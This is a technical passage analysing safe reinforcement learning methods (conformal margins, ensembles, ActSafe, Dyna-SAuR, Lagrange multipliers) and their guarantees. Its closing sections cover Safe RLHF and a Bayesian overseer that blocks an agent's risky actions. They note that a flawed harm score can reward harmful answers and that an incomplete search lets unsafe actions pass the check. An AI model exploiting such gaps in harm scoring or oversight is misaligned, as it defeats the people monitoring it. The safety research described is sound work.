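In practice the adaptive rule would react before the fifteenth miss. With a step size of 0.005 and a working rate of 0.05, the margin becomes infinite after at most 11 misses in a row, which may still be enough to hit something. A step size of 0.05 reduces that number to two but makes the margin erratic. A single miss then lowers the working rate from 0.05 to 0.0025, which makes the margin infinite if fewer than 399 errors have been recorded. After two misses in a row, the margin stays infinite for about 20 steps.

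When the margin is infinite, the filter has no admissible control and cannot enforce anything. Gibbs and Candes's theorem still counts that step as a success, because no error can exceed an infinite margin. Capping the margin would make the filter usable again, but the working rate could then keep falling, and the theorem would no longer guarantee the limit on misses. Zhou and colleagues report neither the step size they used nor what the robot does when no control is admissible.

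Gibbs and Candes proved a stronger result for short periods in 2021, but this local bound holds only for a model that nobody refits, data from a hidden Markov model and a known amount of change over time. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), notes that one cannot reasonably expect any of these conditions in practice, and removes all three for a more elaborate method called DtACI. Zhou and colleagues use the simpler update and refit their model after every episode, so the 2021 bound does not apply to their method. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) describes another favourable case, in which the margin settles at the correct value if the method adjusts it directly, with steps that shrink at a suitable rate, and the errors are independent and identically distributed. This case does not cover a robot that moves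 around and learns, because its errors are neither independent nor identically distributed.

The mobile robot takes 150,000 steps over ten runs of 50 episodes with 300 steps each. The long-run limit allows misses on 5% of these steps, so even if the adaptive rule works as intended, there could be about 7,500 misses, and all of them could be breaches of the barrier condition.

These breaches need not be collisions. Take a robot that is 0.05 from the edge of the obstacle, where cˢ = 0.65² − 0.36 = 0.0625. With η = 0.5, the robot breaches the condition if the next value is below 0.031, but it collides only if that value is below 0. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 changes cˢ by about 0.013 at that distance, so noise would have to push the robot a further 2.4 standard deviations to take it from the limit of the condition to the obstacle, and many more if the robot started far from the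 obstacle.

Most misses would not breach the condition. An error in the safe direction is harmless, which removes half of the 7,500 if the errors are symmetric. An error in the dangerous direction causes a breach only if the filter had let the robot go to its limit or close to it. In open space, the planner's control usually satisfies the condition by a wide margin.

So the simulations could be free of collisions even though the rule allows thousands of errors, largely because there is a margin between a breach and a collision. That margin depends on η and on the size of the errors near the obstacle, and the adaptive rule controls neither. A designer who raised η towards 1 to let the robot approach obstacles faster would use up the margin without changing the 5%.

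### Thirty million episodes

The second theoretical claim of Zhou and colleagues is the regret bound from LC³, which is of order √(P(P + n + K)K³T) for P features, n state coordinates, K steps and T episodes, apart from constants and logarithms. If the cost of a step lies between 0 and 1, an episode can cost at most K, and the regret can never exceed KT, however badly the learner behaves. The bound says something only when it is below this trivial limit, which requires

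T > P(P + n + K)K.

For the mobile robot, this is 200 × 502 × 300, or about 30 million episodes. At three seconds per episode, the robot would have to drive nonstop for almost three years. After the simulation's 50 episodes, the bound is still about 780 times the trivial limit.

Such bounds hold for the worst system that satisfies the assumptions, so a typical learner does much better. Kakade and colleagues note that the number of features can be a large overestimate of how much there is to learn. If the data effectively involved only ten directions in feature space, the threshold would fall to about 940,000 episodes. Even then, the theorem could not explain why the algorithm learned the simulated pendulum task within 50 episodes.

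The theorem also doesn't cover this algorithm, because its proof requires the learner to use the most favourable model in the confidence set, and this algorithm draws one at random. Zhou and colleagues cite a summary of the theorem by Luo and colleagues, who extended it to a learner that chooses only among policies that satisfy the barrier condition. But the learner they ran also draws its model at random, plans without the safety condition, and then corrects each control. They describe these steps as a way to save computation and don't analyse them in their proof.

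The filter causes a more basic problem than the random draw does. Zhou and colleagues' cost function includes only the distance to the goal and the control effort, so their planner ignores obstacles and the filter can leave the robot stuck in front of one. Suppose the robot knows W* exactly, but a U-shaped wall stands between it and the goal. If it spends 200 steps of every episode inside the U, at an extra cost of 1 per step compared with the best safe policy, its regret grows by 200 per episode, so no bound proportional to √T can hold, whatever model it draws.

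The robot is less likely to get stuck at the round obstacle in the simulation, because a little noise or drift pushes it to one side and the filter then lets it slide past. The theorem of Luo and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming a planner that takes the safety condition into account.

The changing margin may also exclude the best safe policy after a series of misses, and the proof requires that policy to be among the learner's options in every episode. If regret is instead measured against the best policy without any safety constraint, the learner's caution adds to the regret in every episode, and the regret again grows in proportion to T.

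### Conformal prediction for whole trajectories

Whole trajectories can be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, even though the steps within each one are not. This happens when a robot follows the same policy from many independent random starting points. Two methods published in 2026 use this property to obtain a guarantee for a complete run.

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, train a neural network to predict the next state and apply it K times to predict a trajectory. They multiply the prediction error at each step by a weight, and the largest weighted error is the trajectory's score. Since early predictions are usually better than late ones, the weights allow narrow margins at the start and wide ones at the end. The conformal threshold defines a region around each predicted state, and with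 probability 90% the real trajectory stays inside all these regions. A starting state passes the check if none of its regions touches an unsafe state.

Ma and colleagues calibrate on 1,000 trajectories and check 2,000 new starts. If a share v of them passes, their theorem gives a lower limit for the probability that a whole trajectory is safe:

(v − 0.03) × 0.9 × 0.95.

The 0.03 allows for the limited number of starts, the 0.9 comes from the conformal threshold, and the 0.95 comes from the confidence level of the check. Even if every start passes, the limit is only 83%, far below what most people would want from a drone. But it covers every step of the run and requires no assumption about the shape of the noise.

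The theorem assumes that the 90% guarantee holds for every fixed starting state, but conformal prediction provides it only on average over starting states, so the failures could all come from a few of them. This weakens the result only slightly. If a share x of all possible starting states would pass, at least a share x − 0.1 both passes and stays inside the predicted regions, however the failures are distributed. The theorem uses 0.9x instead, and the two bounds are equal when x = 1.

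The experiments cover seven simulated tasks, including a cart that balances a pole, a car that follows a lane, and drones that avoid obstacles. On the cart, none of the five competing methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps (one second), while the policy trained by Ma and colleagues had a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds). In the drone tasks, some competitors also passed the check over long periods, but only because they had learned to hover almost in place. The new method earned much more reward there. On a simulated runner, two competitors earned more reward than the new method but were less safe.

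The guarantee covers the finished policy when its starting states come from the same distribution as those used for calibration, but it does not cover training. A real machine could not learn this way, because the dynamics model begins with data from random controls and training takes between 60,000 and 9 million steps. These steps are simulated, and a violation often just ends the episode.

In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) attach the probability to a planning problem, which consists of a map with obstacles, a start, a goal and a time limit. For each calibration problem, they make several plans with the nominal model, carry them out on the true system, and record the largest distance between the planned and actual paths. They use the conformal threshold of these distances as the margin.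 A planner then enlarges every obstacle and shrinks the goal by this margin, and solves the new problem as if the nominal model were exact.

With α = 10%, the true path stays within the margin in at least 90% of problems from the same distribution. Natraj and colleagues emphasise that this doesn't guarantee the same rate for any particular task. A robot that always faces the same narrow passage might fail every time, if such passages make up less than a tenth of the calibration problems.

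Tests of the method used a vehicle that is 5% to 20% slower than its nominal model, and a drone with random disturbances and a learned model. Each system had 100 calibration problems and 100 test problems, with five round obstacles on a map of 25 by 25 units. For the drone, the share of returned plans that succeeded rose from about 80% at a required level of 30% to 100% at a required level of 90%. Planning without a margin succeeded in about 55% of the same problems. At stricter levels, the planner more often found no plan.

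Two details make the theoretical guarantee weaker than these figures suggest. The success rate counts only problems for which the planner returned a plan, while the theorem averages over all problems. If the planner solved 60 problems out of 100 and the ten permitted errors all fell among those 60, only 83% of its plans would be covered. The theorem also requires the largest deviation among all plans that work under the nominal model. Natraj and colleagues approximate this with ten plans per problem, but an eleventh plan made in the same way would deviate more than all ten about one time in eleven. The observed success rates are well above the required levels, so neither weakness did visible harm in these tests.

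Calibration would be the dangerous part on a real robot, because it requires 1,000 runs with plans that have no margin yet, on a system whose behaviour is unknown. If those plans succeeded at the same rate as the drone's plans without a margin, about 450 runs would miss the goal or end in a collision before the robot had its first plan with a margin.

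## What changes when the policy and the model are neural networks?

A grid of Fourier features grows too large once a machine has more than a few state coordinates, and the features fit badly when a foot strikes the ground. Neural networks handle both problems better, so learners for walking robots and camera images generally use them. But most of the safety arguments so far relied on a model that is linear in W, for which the regression error has an exact formula. A multilayer network is not linear in its weights, and many settings of the weights give the same predictions, so there is no single W* for a confidence set to enclose. Nobody has a practical formula for a set of networks that provably includes an accurate one.

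Without such a set, nothing limits the model error that a fixed safety margin has to cover. Conformal margins still work because they accept any predictor, but they keep the weaknesses they had with simpler models. Barrier functions are also harder to supply. A 64-by-64-pixel colour image consists of 12,288 numbers, and no engineer can write down which such images show a robot that can still stop in time.

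### Networks that agree and are wrong

The usual substitute for a confidence set is an ensemble, a handful of networks trained on the same data from different random initial weights. Their predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce, and the learner treats the spread of the predictions as a measure of model error.

However, the networks in an ensemble may still agree where they have no data. In the earlier example, the robot's drift changed with position, and all its data came from about 1 metre away from the wall. The linear model gave an interval of ±1.4 metres for the drift at the wall, which was appropriately wide given the lack of data there. Five networks might predict drifts of −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02 metres per step at the wall. If a draught there pushes the robot towards the wall by 0.15 metres per step, the error in their mean prediction is about ten times the standard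 deviation of the predictions. A plan could pass a safety check under all five networks and still end in a collision. Adding more networks would hardly help, because they would share the same data, architecture and training method, and so probably the same error.

### A favourable model for the task, an unfavourable one for safety

One response is to keep a learned model and use the ensemble cautiously. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, state the problem as

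maximise J_r(π, f) over π ∈ Π and f ∈ Q, subject to J_c(π, f′) ≤ d for every f′ ∈ Q.

Here Q is the set of plausible models, J_r the expected reward of an episode, J_c its expected total safety cost and d the limit on that cost. The objective uses the model in Q with the highest expected reward, while the constraint must hold even under the model with the highest expected safety cost. This separates the two uses of the model that Zhou and colleagues' formula combined, but it bounds an expected cost rather than a probability of failure.

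For a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe maximises the model's uncertainty along the trajectory, subject to the same constraint, and only then switches to the reward. It explores first because the best policy may lie outside the set that the learner can currently certify as safe. If the reward is the same everywhere inside that set, maximising reward alone doesn't lead the learner to the set's edge, so it never collects the data that would enlarge the set.

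For Gaussian-process models, As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's policy keeps its expected safety cost within the budget. The proof requires at least one policy that is safe from the start. The theorem also gives a number of exploration episodes that is enough to find a nearly optimal policy, but this number grows with the sixth power of the episode length, a factor that alone reaches 10¹⁸ for episodes of 1,000 steps.

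The neural version works from camera images. It learns a compressed state and an ensemble of models that predict how this state evolves. Searching the ensemble for the worst case over a whole trajectory would be expensive, so the algorithm adds a penalty to the safety cost of each step:

c(x, u) + λ‖σ(x, u)‖,

where σ is the disagreement between the networks. With a suitable λ, the penalised cost is an upper bound on the true one, but nobody knows that value for a real task, and As and colleagues tune λ by hand. Suppose the budget is 25 per 1,000 steps and the average disagreement is 0.01. With λ = 1, the penalty uses up 10 of the 25 units. With λ = 3, it comes to 30, and the learner rejects even a policy that never causes any harm.

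In the experiments with Gaussian processes, a pendulum had a speed limit and a cart with a pole had to stay near the centre of its track. ActSafe stayed within these limits throughout ten episodes of exploration. A version of ActSafe that planned with the average model and an exploration method without constraints both broke them at times. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than either, which As and colleagues attribute to its pessimism.

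The camera experiments used Safety-Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal, press a button or push a box without running into hazards. The learner first collected data for 200,000 steps, during which violations did not count. After that, it exceeded the budget much less than three earlier methods did, and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. In harder versions of the tasks, which gave a reward only near the goal, it exceeded the budget once.

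The budget in these tasks is an average of 25 units of safety cost per episode. A training run has 5 million steps, or 4,800 episodes after the initial data collection, so a learner could accumulate 120,000 units without violating the constraint. That total may be acceptable if each unit represents a scratch, but not if it represents a crash.

### One limit for each sampled model

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces the search for the worst model with a list of M sampled models, and the policy has to meet the limit under each of them:

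maximise J_r(π, μ) subject to J_c(π, fᵐ) ≤ d − Δ for m = 1, …, M, and U(π, μ) ≥ υ.

The model μ is the best fit to the data, so this learner is not optimistic about reward. The last condition makes it explore. In that condition, U is the total model uncertainty expected under the policy and υ is a threshold. The condition has no effect when the policy with the highest reward is already informative enough. When no safe policy satisfies it, little remains to be learned and training stops.

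The safety theorem again covers only Gaussian processes. The learner draws its models from the prior before it sees any data, then clips them to the current error bars after each episode. With enough draws, at least one is likely to be within a distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere, and the allowance Δ covers the remaining gap. The number of draws needed can be very large because a draw has to be close in every state coordinate at once. If a draw has a 0.7% chance of being close in each coordinate, 95% confidence that at least one draw is close in all of them takes about 61,000 draws for two coordinates and about 1.2 billion for four.

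The allowance is demanding as well. With n state coordinates, K steps, noise of standard deviation σ and a safety cost of at most C per step, it is

Δ = ζ√n·K²C/σ.

If each unsafe step in the robot and wall example has a safety cost of 1, a model accurate to 1 centimetre requires an allowance of 9,000 unsafe steps in a 300-step episode. Reducing the allowance to one step would require a model accurate to about a thousandth of a millimetre.

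The experiments don't do this. The Gaussian process experiments use 30 draws, and the main results come from a sampling method that draws a new model error at every step, which the theorem doesn't cover. The learner still stayed within its limits on the pendulum and the cart-pole, while a version that applied the limits only to the average model violated them on both.

The neural version uses five networks and has no guarantee, since all five may be far from the truth. Its most interesting test used a remote-controlled race car, which had to drive round an obstacle made of tyres, with 60 control decisions per second. The safety cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the budget allowed light contact with the tyres. The learner started with 25,000 steps, about seven minutes of driving, collected by a safe but suboptimal policy. Over 75 further episodes, repeated three times, it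 improved on that policy and stayed within the budget. A version that averaged the five predictions had higher collision costs.

### Staying where the model is reliable

An expected cost allows occasional failures by design, so Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, return to the safety filter. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, learns the filter instead of requiring a barrier function. It repeats four steps:

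1. It trains an ensemble on all the data so far, and counts a state and control as "certain" if the remaining uncertainty about the next state is below a threshold.
2. Inside the learned model, it trains a filter to avoid both failures and uncertain regions. A failure at this stage costs only computing time.
3. It trains a control policy with the filter switched on, partly in the model and partly on the real system.
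4. It adds the new data, which enlarge the certain region, and trains everything again from scratch.

The filter accepts a control a only if w·a ≥ b, where a network sets the direction w and the limit b for each state. For a cart whose motor force ranges from −1 to 1, w = 1 and b = 0.5 would allow only pushes to the right of at least 0.5. The filter would change a proposed force of 0.2 to 0.5 and leave 0.8 unchanged. Eisele and colleagues encode w and b so that the filter can never reject every control, and add a small penalty for being restrictive. When they removed this encoding, the method no longer learned a reliable filter.

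They define a state as safe if some policy can avoid failure over a finite horizon with probability at least 1 − δ, but the training objective does not include this chance constraint or δ. The filter earns 1 for each step in the safe and certain region and −1/(1 − γ) for leaving it, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, its value ranges from −100 if it fails immediately to 100 if it never fails. A value of 50 guarantees an average of at least 138 steps before failure, but a filter can also have this value if a quarter of its runs fail immediately and the rest never fail. Training ends when the simulated runs stop getting longer, rather than when their failure rate falls below a set level.

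Dyna-SAuR still performed well on two tasks. On a cart-pole that had to travel to a goal near the end of its track, it failed at most once in each of ten training runs. On a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state coordinates, it matched the reward of a standard safe-learning method. In both tasks, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than any of the three methods it was compared with. These counts exclude failures during initial data collection for all methods.

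Eisele and colleagues also checked whether the networks agreed on wrong predictions. They compared the ensemble's predictions with the simulator at thousands of states on two slices through the cart-pole's state space. Every prediction in the certain region had an error below 0.01, and the accurate region was considerably larger than the certain one. This is direct evidence that disagreement was a conservative indicator of error, but only for one system with four state coordinates. On the walker, the certain region grew less and the reward soon stopped rising, which they count as a limitation in high dimensions.

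### A price on harm

The other response gives up the model. The learner measures its average safety cost from trial runs and subtracts it from the reward at a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price. The standard update is

λ ← max(0, λ + κ(J_c(π) − d)),

with a small step size κ. If the policy exceeds its budget, harm becomes more expensive, and if it stays below, harm becomes cheaper.

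Take a budget of 25 and κ = 0.02, and suppose that the best policy at price λ has an average safety cost of 50/(1 + λ). The right price is then 1, because it brings the cost to exactly 25. Starting from a price of zero, training goes as follows:

| Round | Price λ | Average safety cost | Excess over budget | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 33.3 | 8.3 | 0.67 |
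| 3 | 0.67 | 30.0 | 5.0 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 28.3 | 3.3 | 0.83 |

Every round exceeds the budget, because the Lagrange multiplier can rise only after a violation. To raise the multiplier from 0 to 1, the excesses must sum to 1/κ, which is 50 units here. With κ = 0.1, they need to sum to only 10, but the first update overshoots, raising the multiplier to 2.5. The next policy then has a cost of 14 and gives up reward unnecessarily.

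Starting with a high penalty would avoid the violations in this example, since the cost would approach 25 from below. This helps a real learner without a model less, because it finds out which controls are harmful mostly by trying them, and the penalty has no effect on a control whose harm it has not yet observed. The policy also changes only a little in each round, so it lags behind changes in the penalty.

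Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*, conclude that such policies become safe only in the limit, with no guarantee of safety during training. They still use the multiplier to train a policy that proposes each control, but then correct the proposal. A second network estimates the future risk of the present state, and the correction depends on whether this estimate is above or below a tolerance, and by how much. In the simplest version, with a tolerance of 5% and an estimated risk of 2%, a control may raise the risk by up to 3 percentage points. If the estimated risk is 9%, the control must lower it by at least 4 percentage points. In tests on robot arms, this nearly eliminated violations in simulation and reduced them by 65% in real tasks. But the risk network also learns by trial and error, so its estimates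 are least reliable early in training, when the robot most depends on them.

A learner with a model can also use a multiplier to enforce the constraint, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. As and colleagues solve their problem with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as the policy approaches its budget. When they used a multiplier method instead, with the same initial data, the learner failed to meet the constraint during training. The race car also used a multiplier method and stayed within its budget, but it had first trained offline on recorded driving, so it was not searching for the right value for the multiplier while it learned to drive.

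### Average harm in language models

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. Wachi and colleagues name Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2023, as a representative way to balance helpfulness against harm. Safe RLHF trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. It then maximises the average helpfulness score subject to a limit on the average harm score, adjusting a Lagrange multiplier during training.

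The language model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and the next piece of text is the control. Unlike the robot's dynamics, the dynamics of a single answer are known exactly, because each new piece is added to the text. How harmful an answer is remains unknown, and the learned harm score can be wrong, so training can favour harmful answers that the score rates as safe. Violations during training matter less than on a robot, at least while the model only writes text and no user reads it.

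The limit on the average score is as weak here as it is for robots, because very safe answers to harmless questions can offset dangerous answers to a few others. Suppose scores above zero mean harm, the limit is zero, and 990 out of 1,000 answers score −1. The other ten could score 60 each, and the average would still be −0.39.

A developer can bound the rate of harmful answers, with a stated confidence, by testing the finished model on fresh prompts. If none of 3,000 answers is harmful, the true rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This means that if the developer repeated the whole procedure many times with newly sampled prompts and answers, the bound would be too low at most one time in twenty. The 95% is not the probability that a particular conversation is safe. The bound also assumes that the judge recognises harm and that users ask the same kinds of questions as the test, which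 is not true of a user who searches for a prompt that causes harm. Even for ordinary users, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 harmful answers in every 10 million.

### A bound over plausible theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio and colleagues, bounds the probability of harm for a given action in a given situation. It replaces the confidence set of weights with a list of theories about the world. Each theory i has a prior probability P(i) and predicts both the data and the probability that an action causes harm. One of them, i*, is true, but nobody knows which.

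The argument starts from the fact that data seldom mislead an observer badly about a true theory. If i* generates the data, the average of 1/P(i* | data) never increases as data arrive. A standard inequality for such processes then says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of i* never falls below δP(i*). With a prior of 1% and δ = 5%, it stays above 0.05% for all time with probability at least 95%. Since i* is on the list, this gives

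P(harm | i*) ≤ max over i of P(i | data)·P(harm | i) / (δP(i*)).

An overseer could compute the right-hand side before every action and block the action if the result is too high. Unlike the union bound, this guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of steps grows, and it doesn't require independent data.

The bound is extremely loose, though. Suppose the data have nearly proved the true theory, under which an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm. Dividing by δP(i*), which is 1/2,000 here, gives a bound of 20%.

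A second result allows a tighter check. If a threshold α is below δP(i*), the true theory's posterior never falls below α, again with probability at least 1 − δ. The overseer can therefore discard every theory with a posterior below α and use the highest probability of harm among the rest. Once the data eliminate all the rivals, the bound equals the true risk of 1 in 10,000. Until then, a single theory with a posterior of 0.06% that predicts certain harm is enough to block the action. This is the cautious check from the robot's confidence set, and it can stop an agent from acting at all while many theories remain plausible.

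Choosing α requires knowing a lower bound on the prior probability of the true theory. If the list omits the true theory, as the five networks omitted the draught near the wall, the guarantee no longer holds. The theories also need a definition of harm precise enough to assign it a probability. Like a per-step chance constraint, the result limits the risk of a single action but not of a long sequence of actions.

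Computing the maximum is also hard when the theories are neural networks. There are too many to list, and exact posterior probabilities are infeasible to compute, so a practical overseer would have to search for dangerous theories that still fit the data. If the search misses one, the reported maximum is too low, and an action can pass the check when it should not.
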